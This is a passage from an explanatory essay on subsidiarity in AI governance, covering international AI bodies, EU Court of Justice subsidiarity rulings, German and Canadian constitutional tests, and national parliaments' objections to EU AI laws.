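| Council of Europe convention on AI | Commit states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No power to fine companies; excludes national defence |
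| Network of government AI institutes | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | Members and developers take part voluntarily |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Draft an instrument by consensus | The result may not be binding |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and confined both to non-military uses of AI. The panel provides the shared science that many countries need, and its lack of power suits that job. The dialogue can help governments find common ground, but it can't require them to report an incident.

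The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and a conference of the parties reviews how it is working. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state decide how to deal with other private companies. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. These terms leave national governments a lot of room, as subsidiarity would suggest for human rights protections at home, but they do little to control frontier AI development.

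The network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Australia, Britain, the EU and the United States, but not China. It is well suited to model testing because members can compare methods without giving up their own judgement. Membership does not legally oblige them to share news of incidents. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

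Informal arrangements can also escape scrutiny. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch warn that subsidiarity works best on formal decisions, while guidance and shared practices can shape what states do without any formal decision. If every regulator comes to use the network's tests, national parliaments should ask who chose them.

The talks on autonomous weapons came closest to producing new law in 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. On 21 November they decided to start drafting an instrument, but its legal status remains open and the decision does not yet restrict any weapon.

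### When states refuse to consent

The main objection to using subsidiarity above the state is that the insufficiency and added-value tests can show that a problem needs a global body, but they can't make governments join one or make it accountable to the people it affects. For example, more than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, but Russian objections blocked a binding mandate because the convention works by consensus, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

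Jachtenfuchs and Krisch cite a partial answer from the legal scholar Mattias Kumm, who challenges the idea that states are bound only by rules they have specifically accepted, even when those states unjustly harm outsiders. His argument is persuasive for a training run that could endanger everyone, but it establishes only what a state owes to others and doesn't give them a way to enforce it.

Willing states can go ahead without the rest, as they did with landmines. A smaller agreement works well for reporting incidents, because each new member makes the others a little safer. It works badly for a weakest-link risk if the country with the most dangerous laboratory stays out. Members could then refuse to buy AI services from developers that don't allow inspection. That might work, since frontier developers want large markets, but it would let rich countries set terms for everybody else. Many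 developing countries already see some international institutions as tools of domination.

Accountability is harder to fix, because an international body has no electorate of its own. Consent from governments helps, and Jachtenfuchs and Krisch give it more weight when parliaments and the public take part than when ministers and diplomats decide alone. They also expect subsidiarity to protect lower levels better when national courts and parliaments help interpret and police it. An AI treaty could let the body keep its strongest powers only if national parliaments renewed them every few years, and could require it to publish its reasons whenever it found that a state had failed.

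An international body cannot reliably stop anything if any national parliament can ignore it, so how much control states keep should depend on which function the body is performing. States can remain free to reject scientific advice or a technical standard. If they agree to verified limits, they should have to give long notice before leaving, so that none can withdraw the day before an inspection. They should obey an emergency halt first and challenge it afterwards, provided that the halt expires quickly and automatically.

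Incident reporting needs the least new authority, so governments could start there. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. The Australian government is considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, which could set a legal deadline for reporting breaches to the government. Australia and the United States could also promise to share warnings and let other countries join later.

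## How courts have ruled when subsidiarity was disputed

If an AI treaty limits what an international body may do, somebody will have to decide whether it has kept to those limits. Courts are the usual choice, and some have decades of experience with subsidiarity or a similar principle. Lawyers call a principle justiciable if a court can apply it to decide a case and strike down a law.

The EU's Court of Justice has had the power to annul EU laws for breaching subsidiarity since the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993. It had never done so by June 2026, when Tamara Ćapeta, one of the Court's Advocates General, reviewed the case law in *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta* (Ćapeta, 2026), and it appears not to have done so by early December. Germany's Constitutional Court has struck down several federal laws under a similar test, so the EU record needs explaining.

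### From working hours to menthol cigarettes

In 1993 the Council adopted the Working Time Directive by majority vote as a health and safety measure, capping the average working week at 48 hours and guaranteeing four weeks' paid holiday a year. The British government, which had not voted for it, asked the Court to annul it in case C-84/94, arguing among other things that nobody had shown why the Community needed to act. The Court ruled in 1996 that once the Council had decided to raise the level of protection and harmonise conditions, doing so through minimum requirements needed Community-wide action.

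The judges did strike out one sentence of the directive, which said that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday. The Council had not explained why Sunday had more to do with workers' health than any other day. The judges did not demand a comparable explanation of why the rules had to come from the Community.

According to Ćapeta, the Court has relied on essentially the same reasoning in most of its later cases. One example is C-491/01, in which British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco challenged a 2001 directive that lowered the permitted tar in cigarettes, enlarged health warnings and banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild". In its 2002 judgment, the Court first ruled in the states' favour that subsidiarity applies to laws on the internal market, because the EU shares that power with the states. But it then found that the directive aimed to remove trade barriers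 caused by differing national rules, and that the variety of those rules showed the states could not do this individually.

On that reasoning, the more the states disagree about a rule, the better the EU's case for replacing their rules with its own. In Koethenbuerger's model of spillovers, by contrast, disagreement between regions makes a uniform central choice less attractive.

The Court had a better argument in Vodafone, C-58/08, which concerned the price of using a mobile phone abroad. When a Spanish customer calls home from Germany, the German network charges the Spanish operator a wholesale price, and the Spanish operator charges the customer a retail price. A 2007 regulation capped both. Vodafone and other operators argued that national regulators could have dealt with retail prices. The Court replied in 2010 that the two prices depend on each other, so the EU could reasonably decide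 to regulate them together. A wholesale cap alone might not have lowered customers' bills, and operators might have struggled to cover their wholesale costs if only retail prices had been capped.

This is a real spillover argument, because the Spanish regulator has no power over what the German network charges. The Advocate General in the case, Miguel Poiares Maduro, added that national politics tends to neglect cross-border services of this kind.

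Estonia tried a different argument in C-508/13. A 2013 directive restricted the accounting information that states could demand from small companies. Estonia already had an efficient electronic reporting system and thought the directive would make matters worse there, so it complained that the EU had not considered its situation. The Court held in 2015 that subsidiarity does not limit the EU's powers based on any one state's circumstances, even if that state is ahead of the others. A country with an excellent AI regulator therefore can't use subsidiarity in court to keep powers that the EU is taking over from the other states.

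In 2016, the Court ruled in C-358/14 on a challenge by Poland, where menthol cigarettes were popular, to a tobacco directive that banned them. Poland argued that people smoked them in large numbers in only a few states, which could handle the health problem themselves. The Court said the directive had two interdependent aims, protecting health and helping the internal market to work. It reasoned that even if the states could protect health better, some would ban menthol and others would allow it, which would defeat the market aim. The ruling illustrates Davies's objection, since states could not keep their powers on health grounds once the EU had added an aim that only it could achieve.

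The other case, C-547/14, began when Philip Morris and other companies challenged the directive in the English High Court. The Court of Justice rejected their subsidiarity argument for similar reasons. It said its task was to check whether the legislature was entitled to consider, on the basis of a detailed statement, that the EU could achieve the objective better.

### What counts as a manifest error

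In the Working Time case, the Court said it would intervene only if the Council had made a manifest error, misused its powers or manifestly exceeded its discretion. A manifest error is a mistake so plain that judges can see it without redoing the legislature's assessment. Suppose the EU takes over the supervision of some AI systems on the grounds that national authorities have too few experts. A court applying this standard would intervene if, for example, it was plain from the EU's own figures that the authorities were fully staffed, but it would not work out for itself how many experts are enough.

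The Court still gives the legislature this much discretion on related questions. On 12 November 2026, it dismissed seven Polish challenges to EU climate laws, including the 2035 emissions standard for new cars. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026) that the legislature has broad discretion where it must make complex political, economic or technical choices. In such cases, a law breaches proportionality only if it is manifestly unsuitable for its aim. AI regulation involves all three kinds of choice, so a challenger could expect the same treatment.

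Even when judges won't second-guess the legislature's conclusion, they can check whether it gave reasons. Early on, they required little explanation. In cases on bank deposit guarantees in 1997 and biotechnology patents in 2001, the Court found the reasons adequate although neither law mentioned subsidiarity explicitly. By 2016, the Court said it had to check both the substance of the subsidiarity test and the procedural safeguards in Protocol No 2, such as the detailed statement.

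For the menthol ban, the Court found enough material in the Commission's proposal and impact assessment. It had also relied on an impact assessment in Vodafone, mainly when considering proportionality. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General in the Polish tobacco case, was less satisfied with the directive's own text. She accepted that the supporting documents were sufficient but, as Ćapeta notes, urged the institutions to avoid stock phrases and give reasons specific to each law.

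The Court's shift toward examining the institutions' reasons is an improvement, because judges can compare an explanation with the evidence behind it. But the Court lets the institutions draw on the whole legislative file, so a weak explanation in the law itself does little harm to their case.

### Laws that failed on competence

The Court has enforced conferral, the rule that the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, much more strictly than subsidiarity. In C-376/98, Germany challenged a 1998 directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies. The EU had adopted it as an internal market measure because it had no power to harmonise national health laws. In 2000, the Court annulled the whole directive. It accepted that banning tobacco advertisements in magazines could help magazines circulate between countries, but found that banning them on posters, parasols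 and ashtrays did nothing to help trade.

The Court said that the internal market article gives the EU no general power to regulate the market, and that differences between national rules are not enough to justify using the article. Germany had also pleaded subsidiarity, but the Court did not need to consider that argument. The EU passed a narrower advertising ban in 2003, and the Court upheld it.

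More recently, in C-19/23, Denmark challenged the 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages. The treaty gives the EU some power over working conditions but excludes pay. In November 2025, the Court annulled two provisions because they interfered directly with pay: the list of criteria that states with a statutory minimum wage had to use when setting it, and a rule that stopped states with automatic indexation from lowering the wage. The Court upheld the rest of the directive.

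Judges are more comfortable ruling on a law's legal basis than on subsidiarity because they can determine the legal basis from the law and the treaty. In the Polish climate cases, the Court said that legal basis depends on objective factors such as the law's aim and content, not its likely effects, because assessing those effects is inevitably speculative. Subsidiarity requires that kind of assessment because it means predicting what the states would achieve without the EU law and what the EU would achieve with it.

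Someone who thinks an EU AI law goes too far therefore has a better chance arguing that the EU lacked the power to pass it than that it breached subsidiarity. But if the law actually helps AI products move between countries, the internal market article will usually give the EU that power, even if member states were managing well on their own.

### The French deputies' case

No national parliament used its right under Protocol No 2 to challenge an EU law in court until August 2024, almost 15 years after the Lisbon Treaty introduced that right. The French National Assembly is the applicant in that case, C-553/24, but a minority, Marine Le Pen and 87 deputies, started it. The French constitution lets 60 deputies do this. The government forwarded the application, as it had to, and stressed that the Assembly was acting alone.

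The deputies want the Court to annul the EU's 2024 regulation on asylum and migration management. The regulation requires all member states to help those under migratory pressure. A state can choose to take in asylum seekers from another country, pay money, or provide support such as staff and equipment. The deputies object mainly to relocation, which they say damages national sovereignty, identity and security. Hungary supports them, while Greece, Spain and the Commission support the European Parliament and the Council, which adopted the regulation.

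Ćapeta first had to decide what a parliament may argue. An ordinary action for annulment can rely on several grounds at once, so the Court had never needed to draw a sharp line between subsidiarity and its neighbours in Article 5. An action under the protocol can rely only on subsidiarity. She sorted the deputies' five claims accordingly:

| Claim | What it is about, in Ćapeta's view | Admissible? |
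|---|---|---|
| The treaties leave public order and internal security to the states | Conferral | No |
| Relocation stops states from performing their essential functions | Conferral | No |
| The scheme imposes harmful costs | Proportionality | No |
| Nobody has shown that relocation works | Proportionality, or conferral if it attacks the aim itself | No |
| Nothing shows that the states, alone or together, could not manage arrivals better than the EU | Subsidiarity | Yes |

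She would let judges check conferral only at first glance, by asking whether the treaty contains the legal basis the law names and whether the law could plausibly fall under it. For anything further, the deputies would have to bring an ordinary action before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, where they would also face stricter rules on who may sue.

The deputies challenged the regulation's purpose. When the Council pointed out that they had never explained how the states could do better, they replied that a common asylum policy was itself the problem. Ćapeta rejects this argument because, once the EU has a power, it may decide which problems need legislation, and subsidiarity concerns only whether EU action is necessary to solve them. She acknowledges that a broader reading would have the advantage of letting a political minority contest aims that its own government had approved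 in Brussels. But she thinks the Court's existing interpretations of conferral and proportionality leave little room for that reading.

Davies criticises this narrow reading, which makes the parliamentary action weak by design. A parliament can't use the action to object that an AI rule is too heavy-handed in pursuing a worthwhile aim, or that the aim isn't worth the loss of self-government.

On the one admissible claim, Ćapeta agrees with critics of the Court's past reasoning, including Davies, who wrote the 2025 chapter "The Working Time Case and the Death of Subsidiarity". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026) summarises her view of harmonisation as "a possible tool to achieve a proper and distinct goal". In her view, the legislature in an internal market case should first establish that barriers to trade exist and then show that harmonised rules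 are the best way to remove them.

She would keep the standard of review light, with judges accepting the institutions' conclusion if it is rational but insisting on an explanation written for the particular law. Such a "tailor made" justification, in the words of the press release, would force the institutions to think about whether the EU must act and give judges reasoning to examine.

She also rejects the deputies' suggestion that the Court should consider what the states could do by cooperating outside the EU. She argues that the states created the EU to handle common problems jointly, and that its procedures have more democratic legitimacy than deals between governments. So the Court should compare EU action only with what states could do alone. That leaves out some useful alternatives, such as an agreement among the 27 national AI authorities to accept one another's model evaluations.

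She applies the test generously. The regulation's recital on subsidiarity mostly repeats the treaty, as she admits, and the Commission did no impact assessment. She still finds enough justification in the Commission's proposal, a substitute assessment commissioned by the European Parliament and a series of policy documents going back to 1986. Some of the passages she relies on are specific, such as those on the uneven burden on countries where migrants first arrive. Others contain little more than the claim that a common problem needs a common approach, which is hard to distinguish from the stock phrases she wants the Court to reject.

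Ćapeta also reasons that a law fixing problems left by earlier EU legislation seems to call for EU action, particularly if the problems come from insufficient action by the states. This makes sense for sharing responsibility between countries, because no state can oblige another to help it. As a general rule, though, it would make it too easy for the EU to justify new laws by pointing to its earlier ones. The Commission's two-sentence case for changing the AI Act also relied on the EU having already legislated.

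She proposes that the Court dismiss the action. Her opinion doesn't bind the judges, who began deliberating after she delivered it on 4 June 2026. In August, eucrim's *Case C-553/24* still listed only the application and the opinion, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. The deputies will probably lose, but the outcome matters less for later cases than whether the judges adopt her requirement for specific reasons and whether they apply it more strictly than she did.

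### Germany's change of course

Article 72(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets the federation legislate on certain shared subjects only when a federal law is necessary in the national interest to establish equivalent living conditions across the country or to maintain legal or economic unity. An earlier version required only a "need" for federal legislation, and for decades the Constitutional Court left politicians to decide whether that need existed. In 1994, parliament tightened the wording and gave the states (*Länder*) a special procedure for bringing disputes to the Court.

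The Court applied the new text strictly for the first time in 2002, when Bavaria challenged a federal law on the training of geriatric nurses. It said the legislature had no margin of judgment exempt from review. Differences between the *Länder* could not by themselves justify a federal law, because they are normal in a federation. To invoke equivalent living conditions, the federation had to show that conditions had diverged so far that they were seriously damaging the country's social fabric, or that this was clearly about to happen. The Court would accept forecasts if the legislature had established the facts carefully and used a sound method.

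The centre can win even under strict review. Bavaria lost on the main point because the judges accepted that common training standards for geriatric nurses were necessary for economic unity. They struck down the rules on nursing assistants, but only because that job fell outside the federation's powers over health professions.

In 2004, the German federal government lost a case over a law that created a new post of junior professor and tried to replace the *Habilitation*, the long second thesis that German academics traditionally write to qualify for a chair. Three *Länder* (states) objected, and the Constitutional Court annulled the law by five votes to three, mainly because a federal framework law on universities had to leave the *Länder* much more room. The majority also found that the federation had not shown the necessity that Article 72(2) of the Basic Law requires. The following year,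 the Court struck down a federal ban on general tuition fees because the government had not shown that different fees in different *Länder* would cause harm on the required scale.

The 2015 case on childcare allowance is the clearest of these examples, because the Court decided it on Article 72(2). The federation was paying €150 a month to parents who did not use a publicly funded nursery place for their toddler. Hamburg challenged the payment, and the Court unanimously annulled it. The Court held that similar benefits in a few *Länder* didn't mean the rest of the country needed one. Nor could the federation justify the allowance as a complement to the right to a nursery place, because each measure had to be necessary on its own. Bavaria then introduced its own allowance, so parents lost the benefit only where their *Land* chose not to pay it.

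Strict review also provoked a political response. A constitutional reform in 2006 limited the necessity test to a list of subjects. The test still applied to economic law and public welfare but no longer to the training of health professions, so the federation could now pass the geriatric nursing law without showing that it was necessary. Politicians may decide to narrow a test of this kind if judges enforce it.

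### Canada asks what happens if one province refuses

Canada's constitution has no subsidiarity clause either, but the country's Supreme Court uses a related test when the federal parliament claims power over a matter of national concern. In 2021, Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta disputed a federal law that set a minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions. The law applied only in provinces whose own carbon pricing was too weak.

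By six votes to three, the Court upheld the law. For the majority, the federal government had to prove provincial inability, and this had several parts:

- The provinces, alone or together, could not constitutionally enact such a law.
- If one province stayed out, the scheme would fail in the others.
- A province's failure to act would have grave consequences outside its borders.

The evidence on the last two points was fairly strong. Canada's emissions fell by only 3.8% between 2005 and 2016 because rises in Alberta and Saskatchewan largely cancelled out reductions elsewhere. Provinces could cooperate, but any of them could withdraw at any time. Besides requiring proof of inability, the majority asked whether the federal power would intrude too far on the provinces. It found the intrusion acceptable partly because provinces could still design their own pricing systems.

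The test resembles the economists' spillover test and the idea of weakest-link risk. It also requires the central government to justify acting by showing harm to outsiders, so federal efficiency is not a sufficient reason.

But it is open to Davies's objection. The majority defined the matter as setting minimum national standards of price stringency. In dissent, Justice Russell Brown argued that this wording guaranteed a finding of provincial inability, since no province can set a national standard. He was right about the wording, but the majority's evidence of cross-border harm doesn't depend on it. A judge could remove the word "national" and still find that one province's emissions affect everyone else.

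### Why the EU record is so one-sided

The vagueness of Article 5(3) seems an inadequate explanation. "Sufficiently" and "better" don't specify how much is enough, but "equivalent living conditions" is hardly more precise, and the German judges still gave it a meaning that decided cases.

A more important difference is that Article 5(3) lets the EU legislature choose the objective, whereas Article 72(2) lists the permitted aims, and the German Court refused to treat uniformity as valuable for its own sake. The federation therefore can't satisfy the test just by announcing that it wants a single rule. Ćapeta's distinction between tools and goals would move EU law partway towards the German approach.

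Some challenges also failed for lack of evidence. The French deputies offered no concrete account of how states could manage without the regulation. In the Working Time case, Britain used subsidiarity only to support its other arguments, not as a separate ground. But the Court's approach is partly responsible for this lack of evidence, because challengers have little reason to collect costly evidence for an argument that has never succeeded. Hungary argued in the French case that the EU should have to prove that the states fall short. That would be fairer, because the EU institutions have the staff and the data.

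The Court also chooses to defer. Ćapeta quotes a leading textbook by Paul Craig and Gráinne de Búrca on the Court's dilemma. If it continues to review lightly, critics will say that it has emptied Article 5 of content, but if it examines the evidence closely, it will have to rule on complex social and economic calculations about which level of government works best. Some critics suspect that the Court favours central power because it is a central institution. This may partly explain its deference, but the German Constitutional Court is also a federal institution and has ruled against the federation.

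The German judges began reviewing laws more strictly after politicians had amended the constitution to encourage it. The Lisbon Treaty gave the EU judges less encouragement to do the same. It let national parliaments go to court but left the substance of the subsidiarity test almost unchanged.

Subsidiarity is only partly a political question, though many people think it is political by nature and that judges should leave it alone. Evidence cannot settle whether a common rule is worth a loss of self-government. But whether one jurisdiction's failure seriously harms another is largely a question of fact, and courts regularly decide such questions in pollution cases. The German and Canadian judgments show that a court can rule on the factual part without taking over the political one, although the line between them will sometimes be disputed.

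The EU figure should also be read with care, because the Court never reviews proposals that the Commission withdraws or governments vote down. The laws that reach it have usually satisfied most member states and the European Parliament, so few are likely to be plainly unjustified. Still, the Court has not annulled a law on subsidiarity grounds in more than 30 years, which makes the threat of annulment weak.

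### What judges could check in an AI case

Suppose the AI Office orders a developer to hand over records about a hiring tool that the developer built on its own model. The developer would rather deal with a national authority and argues that the 2026 amendment, which gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of such tools, breaches subsidiarity. The deadline for challenging the amendment directly has passed, but the developer could still contest the amendment's validity when it challenges the order.

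The company would probably lose. The Commission's two sentences on subsidiarity would not meet Ćapeta's standard by themselves. But the judges would also read the recitals, which say that the same officials already supervise the underlying model, and they would probably find that rational. Because of the Estonian judgment, the company could not rely on its own country having a particularly good authority.

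The result might be different under the other tests. Here is how each would probably treat that power and a temporary central power to halt a dangerous training run:

| Test | Exclusive supervision of hiring tools | Temporary power to halt a training run |
|---|---|---|
| EU, as the Court has applied it so far | Passes, since only the EU can create a single supervisor | Passes |
| EU, with Ćapeta's specific reasons | Passes if the file explains what a central supervisor adds and why national ones fall short | Passes if the file explains why the home state might act too late |
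| Germany's necessity test | Probably fails, since national authorities have not yet had the chance to cause serious harm | Could pass on a careful forecast |
| Canada's provincial inability test | Doubtful, since much of the harm from weak supervision stays at home | Strong case, since one failure could gravely harm other countries |

The EU's current approach hardly distinguishes between the two powers, although the case for central action is much stronger for the training run. A court could draw the distinction without becoming an AI regulator. It would mostly need to read the legislative file and ask:

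- Did the legislature identify a harm, or only differences between national rules?
- Were its statements about national authorities true when it made them?
- Would a failure in one country seriously affect people in others?
- Do the law's exceptions fit the reasons given for it?

The question about exceptions is particularly useful because judges can answer it without knowing how a model works. If a law leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities, delays by those authorities can't be the reason for the law. Whether a lighter arrangement would have been enough is a question of proportionality. A company or a government could raise it, but a national parliament could not if the Court follows Ćapeta.

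Judges are badly placed to estimate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, or to choose between methods of testing it. They can commission expert opinions, but the experts may disagree, and much of the best evidence belongs to the companies. The German approach to forecasts is better. The court leaves the estimate to the legislature but checks that someone established the facts, used a defensible method and recorded both. This approach would also suit cases involving irreversible harms.

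Courts are also slow. In the French case, 22 months passed between the application and the Advocate General's opinion, and the Polish climate cases took about three years. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. Judges can suspend a measure while they consider it, but they rarely do, and they would be reluctant to lift an emergency halt on evidence they had barely seen. An automatic expiry date on this kind of power protects developers and national authorities better than a ruling two years later. The court can then decide whether the authority used the power lawfully, which will affect how the authority acts next time.

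Judges also hesitate to annul a law because they fear leaving a gap in protection. Under EU law, the Court can avoid such a gap by annulling a law but keeping its effects in place until the legislature replaces it. In the French case, the European Parliament and the Council asked the Court to do this if they lost. If the legislature moved an AI oversight power to Brussels without proper reasons, the Court could annul the transfer, leave the AI Office in charge for a year, and make the institutions either justify the change or give the power back.

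## How national parliaments use their power to object

National parliaments can object to an EU law while it is still a proposal, whereas a court can annul it only after the EU has adopted it. Parliaments object through a procedure called the early warning system. Between 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, and November 2025, they forced a formal review only three times, and none of those cases concerned AI.

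### Eight weeks and 54 votes

The European Union's Protocol No 2, *On the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality*, sets the rules. The Commission sends each proposal to the national parliaments, the European Parliament and the Council at the same time. Any national parliament, or either chamber of one, then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal objection that explains why the proposal breaches subsidiarity.

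Each of the 27 member states' parliaments has two votes, for a total of 54. Sweden's single chamber casts both, while Germany's Bundestag and Bundesrat have one each.

| Result | Votes needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card, most proposals | 18 (one third) | Whoever made the proposal must review it, then keep, amend or withdraw it and give reasons |
| Yellow card, criminal justice and policing | 14 (one quarter) | The same |
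| Orange card, ordinary legislative procedure only | 28 (a majority) | The Commission must review the proposal and, if it keeps it, justify it on subsidiarity grounds. Parliament and the Council must then consider the question before finishing their first reading |

After an orange card, 55% of the Council's members (15 of the 27 governments) or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can end the proposal. The card mainly forces an early debate, because 15 opposing governments could already have stopped the proposal. A law under the ordinary procedure normally needs the support of at least 15 governments.

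The eight weeks for objections start only when every language version of a proposal is ready. The European Commission's letter *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union* (2025) opened the period on 4 September for a proposal dated 16 July, so parliaments that could work from an early version had about seven extra weeks.

A reasoned opinion can cover only subsidiarity. The EU's General Court confirmed in November 2024 that the protocol gives national parliaments no role in checking proportionality. A parliament that thinks an AI rule is too burdensome can still say so in the "political dialogue", an exchange of letters with the Commission, but those letters carry no votes.

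### The three yellow cards

The EU had 27 members in 2012 and 28 in 2013 and 2016, so the thresholds varied slightly.

| | Right to strike, 2012 | European Public Prosecutor, 2013 | Posted workers, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Votes needed | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| Support needed in the Council | All governments | All governments | A qualified majority |
| Outcome | Withdrawn | Kept; 20 states went ahead without the rest | Kept and adopted |

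The 2012 proposal dealt with how the right to strike fits with companies' freedom to do business across borders. Several parliaments argued that the EU had no power over strikes, which is an objection about conferral rather than subsidiarity. The Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that it breached subsidiarity. It said the proposal lacked the necessary support in the European Parliament and the Council, where a single government could veto it. The proposal therefore failed because of political resistance, which the yellow card had revealed early.

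The objections to a European Public Prosecutor, who would investigate fraud against the EU budget, were closer to the treaty test. Some parliaments thought that their own prosecutors did this well enough, or that the Commission hadn't shown otherwise. The Commission decided within weeks to keep the proposal. The governments then changed it a great deal, giving each participating country a prosecutor in the central office and leaving national authorities a share of the work. They still couldn't all agree, so 20 states set up the office among themselves in 2017. The outcome was again political, but it respected subsidiarity fairly well because a state that trusted its own prosecutors could stay out.

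The posted workers proposal required employers who temporarily send staff to another EU country to follow more of that country's pay rules. According to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), 14 reasoned opinions from 11 states had no effect. Ten of those states were in central and eastern Europe, where many firms competed on lower wages, and the other was Denmark. The Commission replied that posting workers is a cross-border activity by definition. That was a reasonable answer on subsidiarity, and the opponents had too few votes in the Council to block the law on other grounds.

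A yellow card has changed the outcome only where a single government could have blocked the proposal anyway. The posted workers case is the closest precedent for AI, because the AI Act and its 2026 amendment are based mainly on the internal market article, which also requires only a qualified majority.

### Fewer objections, on scattered subjects

The Commission received 84 reasoned opinions in 2013 and none in 2019, a year of European elections with few new proposals. The number rose to 32 in 2022, then fell to 22 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

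The European Parliament and the Commission count reasoned opinions separately. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)493* (2024) show that Parliament recorded 34 in 2022, two more than the Commission. The two counts agree for 2023 and 2024. IPEX, the database through which parliaments share their EU documents, recorded 18 for 2025. Its figure covers files that parliaments uploaded and labelled as reasoned opinions, so it may not match the institutions' totals.

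Only eight of the 39 national parliaments and chambers objected to an EU proposal in 2024. They sent 14 opinions, six of them from Sweden's Riksdag. The subjects included traineeships, plastic pellets and the welfare of dogs and cats, but not AI, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Annual Report 2024* (2025).

No proposal came near a yellow card in 2024 or 2025. The most contested proposal in 2024 was a common method for calculating large companies' taxable income, which drew six votes against it from Ireland, Malta and Sweden. All three argued that the EU had no power over direct taxation, so this was another dispute about conferral. The most contested in 2025 was a plan to phase out Russian gas, which drew four votes against it from Hungary and Slovakia. Both governments opposed the plan for reasons largely unrelated to subsidiarity.

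### Why so few?

The eight-week deadline makes it hard to collect 18 votes, because each parliament has to choose a proposal, analyse it, agree a text and persuade others to do the same. But parliaments collected enough votes three times under the same deadline and similar thresholds, so neither the deadline nor the thresholds explain why reasoned opinions have become rarer since 2013.

Limited staff and information are probably part of the problem. COSAC, the conference of parliamentary committees on EU affairs, surveyed parliaments for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. In the survey, 31 parliaments and chambers said they used information from their government when checking subsidiarity, while only ten said they used analyses by academics or other outsiders. A government that supports a proposal in Brussels has little reason to help its parliament object. Croatia's parliament said it rarely carries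 out the checks.

The weak effect of reasoned opinions better explains their decline. Parliaments issued 65 in 2016, when the Commission kept the posted workers proposal, then 52 in 2017 and 37 in 2018. The European Parliament found little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to them. EU institutions must take account of an isolated objection, and the Commission replies to it, but nobody has to reconsider the proposal. Parliaments are still interested in EU laws, but most prefer to comment on the content. In 2025, they uploaded 377 political dialogue files to IPEX, about 20 for every reasoned opinion.

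There may also be little disagreement about which level should act. The Riksdag, the most active parliament, checked 45 proposals in 2024 and objected to six. If it accepts most proposals, many other parliaments probably have no strong objection to them. The Riksdag finds it worrying if only a few parliaments use the power, and the European Parliament denies that lack of interest explains why so few do.

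The most likely explanation combines the last two. Most proposals don't provoke a dispute about subsidiarity, and when one does, a parliament gains little by objecting alone. A lack of objections is therefore weak evidence that a proposal passes the insufficiency test, since it's possible that no parliament checked.

### What parliaments said about the AI laws

The European Parliament's *COM(2021)0206* lists contributions on the AI Act from seven chambers in six countries, but no reasoned opinions. The Italian Chamber's comments arrived a year after the Commission's proposal and the French Senate's almost two years after it, both far too late to count as formal objections.

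The procedure also didn't cover the rules on general-purpose models, which the legislators added only during negotiations. The protocol gives national parliaments eight weeks to object to a draft law, but it doesn't give them another eight when the legislators amend it. The parliaments therefore had no formal opportunity to contest the Commission's exclusive power over these models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave parliaments stronger grounds to object because it moved supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, and the Commission justified it on subsidiarity grounds in two sentences. Yet no parliament appears to have filed a reasoned opinion. At least seven chambers commented in 2026: the Czech Senate, the Czech Chamber of Deputies, the Italian Senate, the Dutch Senate, the Portuguese Parliament, the Romanian Senate and the Polish Senate. The Council circulated each text as an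 *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality*.

The Czech and Polish senates wrote about the level of protection. The Czech Senate supported most of the changes but warned that companies could abuse a plan to exempt certain systems from registration based on their own assessments. The Polish Senate's EU affairs committee accepted clearer rules but opposed delaying or lowering the requirements. Neither mentioned the transfer of supervision to the AI Office.

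Timing also limited parliaments' influence. The Czech Senate asked its government to report back by 30 September, two months after the law entered into force. COSAC (2025) had already noted that fast-tracked simplification proposals, a category that includes the Omnibus, create organisational difficulties for many parliaments.

The Dutch Senate also used a national power on 24 February, when it placed a scrutiny reserve on the proposal, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Digitaal pakket van de Europese Commissie* (2026). With a reserve, the Dutch parliament tells the other governments that it is still examining a proposal, and the minister has to discuss the proposal with the chamber. A reserve can cover any part of a law and doesn't depend on 17 other votes. For a parliament that wants to change an AI law, influencing its own minister is probably more effective than sending a reasoned opinion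 by itself.

A national parliament could still have used a reasoned opinion to ask the Commission why national authorities would not be enough. The Commission's answer would have given judges specific reasons to examine if a company later challenged the law.

### The argument over reform

In October 2024, COSAC recommended giving national parliaments ten weeks to object and lowering the ordinary yellow card threshold to a quarter of the votes. The European Parliament welcomed these ideas in its resolution of 27 November 2025, but asked for twelve weeks. It also proposed a "green card", which would give national parliaments a more positive and proactive role, and a discussion about creating a "subsidiarity court". It wanted a rebuttable presumption in favour of the lower level where the right level is uncertain.

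The resolution isn't binding. Christian Democrat, Conservative and far-right groups passed it by 337 votes to 245, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved*.

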